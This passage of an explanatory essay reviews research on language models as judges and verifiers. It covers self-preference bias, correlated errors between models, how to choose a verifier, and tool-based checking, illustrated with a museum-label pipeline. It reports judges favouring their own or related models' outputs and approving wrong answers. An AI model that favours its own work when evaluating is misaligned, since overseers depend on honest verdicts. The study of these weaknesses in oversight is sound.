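QwQ-32B chose its own answers by far the most often (first column), but the gold judges favored them nearly as much, so little of its preference appears to be bias. The distilled DeepSeek model was the most biased of the four, even though it chose its own answers only slightly more than half the time. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning ability doesn't reliably remove the bias.

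The score understates the bias of a judge whose answers nearly always deserve to win. Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A bias that would raise a deserved win rate of 50% to 62% would raise one of 92.4% only to about 95%.

The gold judges are also models and may have their own biases. On 100 requests, they gave one model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the gold judges and people agreed on only 74% of the individual choices. The gold judges are therefore more reliable for estimating a judge's average bias than for checking any single verdict.

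### Recognising one's own writing

Earlier researchers had noticed that models acting as judges favoured their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges do this because they recognise those answers as their own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then had each model compare its summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, asking in one call which it preferred and in another which it had written.

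GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than guessing. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries averaged 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 means no preference. Human annotators favoured GPT-4 much less, choosing its summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The model and human figures aren't fully comparable, because GPT-4's averages include comparisons with human-written summaries. The model judges usually rated those summaries lower, and the annotators did not assess them.

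To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to pick its own summary from a pair. As a control, they trained other copies to pick whichever summary was longer, had more vowels, or was more readable. The table shows results for the copies trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
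| Its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Self-preference rose and fell with self-recognition, even when the training had nothing to do with authorship. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. But the two columns are so close that there may be a simpler explanation. The answer to every training question was "1" or "2", so a trained copy may have kept answering the question it had learned, whatever the new prompt was. For example, a copy that always picks the longer summary will give the same answer to "Which did you write?" and "Which do you prefer?"

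The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with the right names to 0.32 with the wrong ones. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Swapping the names can evidently change a judge's verdict, but does not always do so.

### Favouritism or poor judgement

Chen and colleagues found that larger judges were less biased. When Qwen2.5 models compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, a judge that guesses will pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only one comparison in ten, it gets a DBG score of 40 without favouring either model.

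In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates guessing from favouritism. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that rival, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for the replacement. Authorship can explain only the difference between the two probabilities. The fourth column below is calculated from the paper's other two figures.

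| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General requests | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Competition maths | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

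The smallest judge was just guessing. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared with this control, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. GPT-4 even voted for its own worse summaries less often than for other models' worse summaries, on one of the collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so that result depends on its judgement.)

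Some bias remained, and for Qwen2.5 judges on multiple-choice questions it grew with model size, from 2.8 points with 3 billion parameters to 19.3 with 72 billion, although the larger figure comes from only 50 questions. Larger models may make fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of those mistakes may favour their own answers.

A wrong vote harms the museum whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote each label won't help a judge that can't tell good labels from bad ones.

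### Judges that underrate themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 requests, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with other models' equally rated ones, seeing every pair in both orders.

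LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer in both orders 43% of the time, so its bias was 31 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%, a bias of −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly underrated them, and three showed no clear bias. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot a clearly better answer predicted the direction of its bias.

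The baseline in this test does not remove the effect of a judge's stylistic preferences, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Either answer in a pair from other models can be the "given" one, so a preference for long answers cancels out of the baseline. It doesn't cancel when the judge's own answers are unusually long or short. A judge that prefers long answers will seem to favour itself if it writes long ones and to underrate itself if it writes short ones.

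Newer models, by contrast, favoured their own answers to medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

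The two studies measure bias against different references, which may explain part of their disagreement. If all the judges give low scores to a style that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score highly, a model that writes in that style will seem to underrate itself in Yang and colleagues' test. In the medical study, the other judges also give its answers low scores, so the effect cancels out.

### Images and relatives

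*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that can read images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored one another's captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's captions, so an adjusted score above zero means a judge rated those captions higher than the average judge did.

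All 12 models scored their own captions above zero. When the judges had human-written captions for reference, the self-ratings ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their average.

Some judges also favoured related models. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings they gave one another were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models whose training used its data or material from its successors. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other, so a museum can't assume that a judge from another company will be impartial.

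### Why a judge favours its own text

One possible cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked each judge to guess which outputs it had written, and measured the bias as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the judge favours itself. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own, and lower for those it did not. This correlation may not be causal, because the outputs a judge recognises may simply be the ones most typical of its style.

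In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed writing style as a clue to authorship. When authorship was also hidden, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, regardless of who had made the selection. Being told that a selection is its own can therefore bias a judge even when writing style gives no clue. The strength of this effect varies, since similar labels barely changed the ratings of computer code in Khullar and colleagues' tests.

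Another possible cause is familiarity. A text has low perplexity for a language model if the model assigns high probabilities to the words in it, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that model judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do.

Familiarity can't be the only reason judges favour their own answers on programming tasks, because they favour them even over equally familiar ones. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared outputs within the quarter that each judge found most familiar. In that quarter, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but 1.03 on medical conversations, where little self-preference remained.

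Judges may also favour a style or a set of standards that they learned in training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same examples and found DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The makers' own fine-tuned versions, trained with different data and methods, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Training on the same examples probably makes the two models' answers more alike, so a judge would have fewer differences to favour. It could also make the models agree on what a good answer is, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

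### When the bias changes the choice

Suppose model A's label deserves 14 points out of 20 and model B's deserves 15. If model A judges both and adds two points to its own, the museum prints the worse label. If model B's label deserves 18, the museum still prints the better one. If both deserve 15, model A will always choose its own, but visitors get an equally good label. The bias would still mislead a museum that used these verdicts to decide which model to pay for.

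The most useful measurements for a pipeline are those where the judge's own answer is worse. At the rates Roytburg and colleagues measured, Qwen2.5-72B would choose its own answer on about 62 of every 100 multiple-choice questions that it got wrong and a rival got right. If it treated its own answers like other models', it would still choose the wrong answer on about 43, so poor judgement causes more of these errors than favouritism does.

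If model A writes all the candidates, an equal self-preference bonus for each can't change their order. A museum that uses model A to both write and rank ten labels therefore does not need to worry about self-preference, although the ranking may still be poor. For instance, model A might prefer the most predictable of its labels, because familiarity can vary among them. The bonus does matter if each label must reach a pass mark, because it can make a wrong label pass, as in the earlier accept-or-reject checks.

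### Reducing the bias

Hiding which model wrote each answer is easy and prevents labels from swaying the judge, but most of the bias can remain. The medical judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 positions when no names were shown. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell by 0.094 positions.

Rewriting the candidates in a common style removes more of the clues. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 8.4 to 5.9. Rewriting changes a text's style but also makes it less recognisable and less familiar, so these results don't show which change lowered the scores. If the museum tried this, it should print the original label, because the rewriting might change a date. Such an error could still mislead the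 judge.

A more detailed prompt can also help. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but LongCat-Flash-Chat improved by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects from step-by-step reasoning.

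Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each member's self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five image judges, using weights fitted to human ratings. InternVL2.5-8B, judging without reference captions, had rated its own captions at 3.03, but the panel rated them at 0.34. Although it needed five judges instead of one, the panel matched human ratings only about as well as GPT-4o alone, scoring 56.4 against 56.1 on one test set and 59.0 against 61.5 on another.

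Statistical correction is meant to get a similar benefit from a single judge. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge one another's answers and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The models' ratings of themselves ranged from 38% below the other judges' average to 90% above it. The researchers then trained a small network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, based on how both answers compare with the judge's own answer to the same question. The training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

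On 100 new questions, the correction raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better, at 0.89, so the correction is most useful when running all ten judges would cost too much. The correction also depends on knowing what the judge itself would have written. Without that information, the judges' ratings agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most of the judges, such as a preference for long answers, would remain in the average.

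The museum could also stop model A from judging its own labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one model family only for judging, but notes that the bias may persist because different families train on overlapping text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the judges never score their own outputs. Using a judge from another family removes the most direct source of self-preference, but the museum would still have to check whether that judge favours one of the two writers.

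## Using a different model as the verifier

If the museum keeps model A as its generator and uses another company's model to accept or reject the labels, the verifier has no labels of its own to favour. It may still miss model A's errors, since the two models were probably trained on much of the same text.

Shared errors can cancel much of the benefit of a second model. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and a pipeline accepts the first model's answer only if the second picks the same option. If the models err independently, they are both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the questions. Each question has three wrong options, so in about a third of these cases, or 3% of all questions, they pick the same wrong one. They are both right on 49%, so 49 of every 52 accepted answers are correct.

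| How the models' errors overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 49% | 9% | 3% | 94% |
| When both are wrong, they pick the same option 60% of the time | 49% | 9% | 5.4% | 90% |
| The same, and the second model also errs on 60% of the first's errors | 58% | 18% | 10.8% | 84% |
| Identical answers | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

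### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with the 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options.

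Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, since two models that give the right answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error. Neither point helps the museum much, though, because a verifier that makes the same error as the generator will accept it, regardless of why they share it.

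On Helm, the accuracy of two models predicted their agreement better than whether they came from the same company. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and coming from the same company added 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted figure rose to 74%. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered more, adding 7 or 8 points each. Models from different companies can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

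Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company to judge other models' answers, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had given the same ones. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

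### Measuring similarity

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For the two 70% models it is 52%: both are right on 49% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 3%. If they agree on 68.8% of the questions, as in the third row of the table, their similarity is (0.688 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.35. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

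CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If two models split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options, CAPA treats them as nearly identical even though their first choices differ. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the right answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, using CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

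More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, so some correlation between similarity and scores is expected. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. The adjustment doesn't show whether a judge gives a similar model a higher score by accepting more of its wrong answers, which harms a filter, or by recognising more of its right ones, which helps.

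Different models' mistakes may also be becoming more similar. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Upgrading both the generator and the verifier could therefore mean that they share more of their remaining errors.

### What a second judge adds

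The museum might instead keep its existing verifier and add a second one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information each extra judge brings. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Kohli then calculated the correlation φ between each two judges' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err on the same items. The effective number of independent votes from k judges is

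k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average over all pairs. For the nine judges this came to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

For two judges, the formula becomes 2 / (1 + φ). The average φ was about 0.44 for judges from the same family, equivalent to 1.39 independent votes, and 0.39 for judges from different families, equivalent to 1.44. Using a different family therefore added only 0.05 votes. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and was equivalent to 1.25 votes.

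The panel contained only two same-family pairs, so its family comparison is weak evidence. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses models to label data for online shops. φ was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a pair of judges was worth 1.31 independent votes if they came from the same family and 1.49 if they did not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a clear effect of family on one set of comparisons, but family did not account for most of the shared errors. People also disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the judges' shared errors on those pairs may be reasonable readings.

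### Errors that a model repeats every time

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question, so asking several times can expose the guess. This doesn't work if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count a model's wrong default answer as self-consistent when 15 more answers, generated with some randomness, all mean the same thing.

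On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors, which recur across attempts, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a better generator's errors, and the same model is worst at catching them. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers to science questions, it scored a right answer above a varying error 76% of the time, but above a self-consistent error only 63% of the time. A method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers scored 88% on varying errors and 46% on self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing.

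A different model often doesn't repeat the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement on Helm, which covers only questions that both models got wrong and that had few wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly. Llama-3.1-70B is also much larger, so it may have known more of the answers.

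Tan and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the verifier's size or family matters more. They fed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activity to tell right answers from self-consistent errors. They then combined this classifier's score with the score from a similar classifier trained on the generator's internal activity. The table shows how often a right answer outscored an error on the science questions.

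| Second model | Same series as the generator? | Right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 87.9% |

At either size, changing the model series added about 1 point, while using a much larger model added more than 3. This suggests that a second model helps partly because it is different and partly because it has more knowledge. The result comes from one generator and one set of questions, and the method needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give their customers.

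### Thirty-seven models checking one another

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest study of verifier choice. They had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, attempt nine sets of problems and then judge their own and one another's answers. The sets covered school maths, competition maths, sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and common-sense questions, and three covered science and social science. The researchers averaged the results separately for models checking themselves, other members of their family, and models from other families.

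Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy among accepted answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The false acceptance rate F helps explain why. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The strongest models therefore gained the least from checking themselves and were the most useful as verifiers for other families.

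To test whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close two models' solutions to the same problem were, for 24 pairs of models within families and 108 pairs across families. F rose with similarity in both groups, meaning that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models that resembled them, which Goel and colleagues had left open. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show much of a pattern.

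Part of the cross-family advantage may come from differences in the answers being checked. When a strong model checks itself, it checks only a strong generator's answers, which contain few errors, and Zhou and colleagues found that those errors are hard to spot. When the same model checks other families, it also checks answers from weak generators, whose errors are more frequent and more obvious. Lu and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so the museum can't use their averages to estimate how much it would gain by changing the verifier while keeping the same generator.

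Their definition of a family probably biases the result in the opposite direction. Of the 21 post-trained models behind the main comparison, 17 are either Qwen models or versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, which the researchers count as a separate family. Many of the "cross-family" pairs are therefore related models, and unrelated models might differ more.

### What reasoning training changes

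Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after training to reason through problems. The training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also raised F and lowered the gain when models checked themselves. Both, especially Qwen3, became substantially better at verifying answers from other model families.

Self-checking gain fell partly because the generator made fewer errors, which left less room for improvement. Having fewer errors can't explain the rise in F, although the remaining errors may be harder. The improvement across families is easier to interpret because training changed the verifier, while most of the answers it judged came from the same mix of models.

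Another reason for the small gains may be that these models already check their work while solving, so a separate self-check repeats what they have done. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This difference between models would also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models without reasoning training, found that the relative benefit of self-checking grew with the amount of computing used in training.

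### Which tasks benefited

Maths, sudoku and logic puzzles gave the largest gains. In the logic puzzles, the model must assign "true" or "false" to each of several letters so that every clause in a list holds. As with sudoku, a proposed solution is much quicker to check than to find. Matrix multiplication gained less because checking a product is not much quicker than computing it. Questions about science, society and common sense also gained less, for the same reason as the trivia questions earlier.

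Checks by other models, whether from the same family or a different one, helped more on easier tasks, but self-checks did not. That is encouraging for the museum, because comparing a short label with its catalogue entry is easy for most current models. A different model is less certain to help with the claim that the ship on the bowl copies one on a Chinese dish. It may well reject the claim if this is a mistake that only the first model keeps making, but both models may have learned it if it is a popular myth about Delft pottery.

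### When the outsider is weaker

A museum often has to choose between a verifier that differs from the generator and one that is as capable as the generator. Jain tested this on the 86 competition problems for which models had picked the best of their own eight attempts. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points when a stronger model from another family chose instead, and fell by 2.3 points when a weaker one did. Those changes amount to three more correct answers and two fewer, so the result only hints that ability matters.

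*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper justification. Only 21% of the solutions were correct throughout.

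The researchers had 29 models mark the same steps. In the table, a solution counts as accepted if the verifier approved every step, and the last column is calculated from the two measured rates.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (T) | Wrong solutions accepted (F) | Accuracy of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 54% |
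| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 23% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 80% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 84% | 24% |

Llama-3.3-70B is unrelated to any of the three generators, but using it as a filter would raise accuracy by less than 3 points because it approved almost everything. GPT-5 would raise accuracy by 57 points, even though some of the solutions were its own. The verifiers' ranking roughly matched how well they solve hard maths problems, but not their size. The open model gpt-oss-20B accepted far fewer wrong solutions than Llama, which has more than three times as many parameters.

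Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models at maths, could not reliably identify errors in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it found errors more easily in its own. All three models found Claude's errors easier to spot. Claude therefore had more trouble with the other models' errors because those models were better at maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's. The difficulty of Gemini's errors may therefore explain much of its apparent trouble checking its own work.

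Pandit and colleagues found that each of three generators judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they suggest from this that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as generators. But a verifier that approved every step would already match the generator's share, and it could exceed that share just by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones. The result shows that the models could find some of their own errors, but it gives little evidence about whether a weaker model could do the same.

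### One review of each kind

Pipelines can also use both kinds of verifier. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors, and added GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers.

Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64 with the same prompt. Both models found 35 of these errors, compared with about 24 expected if their findings were independent. Together, they still found 85 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006).

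That comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different or because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair was only 4.1 points ahead of two reviews by GPT-5.4, with an uncertainty range of −2.1 to 10.3. The 56.7% was also the best result among the possible pairings of runs, the lowest of which scored 44.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. Most of Claude's fresh reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may again have lowered its score.

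The cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no advantage as a verifier. Its F1 score was 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. The type of work may also matter, since every outside model did better than Claude on the tutorials, but Claude did best on the code. Song did not test either difference for statistical significance.

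By a rough keyword count, outside reviewers flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent in about 7% of their false alarms, possibly because it was missing from their training data. A verifier from another company could likewise reject a correct museum label about an obscure potter if it relied on its training data instead of the catalogue entry.

### Choosing a verifier

For a given generator, the accuracy of accepted work depends on the verifier only through the ratio T/F. A designer can rank models by that ratio, provided T is high enough to avoid discarding too much good work. On the olympiad solutions, the ratio was about 14 for GPT-5, 4 for gpt-oss-20B and 1.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. A verifier with a ratio of 1 does not improve accuracy. The designer has to measure both rates on the generator's own answers, because F can change a lot with the generator.

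If the museum can't measure the ratio yet, it should first look for models that do the task at least as well as the generator, then choose one from another company if there is one. If several qualify, the best choice is probably the one whose wrong answers least often match the generator's. An unrelated but weaker model is a reasonable choice for simple checks, such as whether the entry gives 1911 as the year the potter made the bowl, but a poor one for checks that require knowledge or reasoning it lacks.

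No other model will meet the first condition if the generator is the strongest one available. One option is to have the strongest model check a weaker model's answers instead. Suppose the strongest model is right 90% of the time and the next best 80%. If the weaker model checks the stronger with T = 0.95 and F = 0.80, 91% of the accepted answers are correct. If the stronger checks the weaker with the same T and F = 0.30, 93% are correct, but the filter discards 18% of all answers instead of 6.5%. These rates are invented, and some other rates would favor the original arrangement, so a designer should try both.

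The museum could also have the strongest model check its own work in a fresh context, with narrow questions and more time to reason. Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning made gpt-oss-120B a much better verifier. Its score, which balances T against the share of wrong steps caught, rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference.

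A different, weaker model can still flag possible errors without being allowed to reject a label. The strongest model would check each suggestion against the entry, which is easier than finding the error unprompted, and would dismiss most false alarms. It might also dismiss a correct suggestion because it still rates its original claim as true. The museum should send such disagreements to a curator when the label has to be right.

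## Checking with tools instead of judgement

Unlike a second model's opinion of the museum's label, a tool's result doesn't come from either model's beliefs. According to the catalogue entry, a restorer mended the bowl in 1911 and the museum bought it in 1934, but the label puts the repair after the purchase. A program that compares the two years will reject that order every time, however plausible the label sounds.

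Comparing the years is a simple constraint check, which tests whether values obey stated rules. A calculator checks arithmetic. A search tool retrieves sources that the models may never have learned, such as an article about the Chinese dish that the label mentions. A software test runs code on a chosen input. For example, the museum could give its word-counting program a label of 41 words and see whether it rejects the label. A proof checker could confirm a proof that the program rejects every label of more than forty words, including labels that nobody has tried.

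Some tools are sound verifiers, which means they never accept a candidate that violates the stated specification. F is then 0 in the acceptance formula, so every accepted candidate meets the specification even if the generator is nearly always wrong. The specification may still leave something out. For example, if a player has to make 24 from the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, a program that only checks whether the result is 24 will accept 12 + 12, which doesn't use those numbers.

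### GPT-4 compared with a sound verifier

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati of Arizona State University compared the two kinds of verifier on puzzles that a program can check. They used Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

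GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 problems. In one version, a separate GPT-4 call judged the plan and explained any faults, and the generator tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In the other, a program called VAL checked the plan by following it one action at a time, confirming that each action's preconditions held and that the blocks ended up in the right places.

GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when VAL checked them. Valmeekam and colleagues note that some of the 15-problem gain from self-checking may have come from having more attempts.

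The self-checking loop ended with a wrong plan for 45 problems, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those plans. That proportion overstates how often GPT-4 approved wrong plans, because the loop stops at the first approval and the proportion leaves out most of the plans GPT-4 rejected. The loop produced about 348 plans in all. If nearly all the rejected plans were wrong, GPT-4 approved only about 13% of the wrong plans it checked. But it checked several plans per problem, so it had several chances to approve a wrong one.

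Graph colouring produced the opposite error, with the verifier rejecting correct answers. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. A program can verify a colouring by checking each line once. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 networks correctly on its first attempt but only one when it checked its own work in a loop. It produced correct colourings for 40 networks during the loop, but the GPT-4 verifier recognised none of them. In 39 cases, the verifier objected because it wrongly treated two points as connected.

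*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to four tasks with 100 problems each. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions misleading names.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Sound verifier gives only the verdict | Sound verifier also names the first error | Up to 15 separate attempts, sound verifier |
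|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

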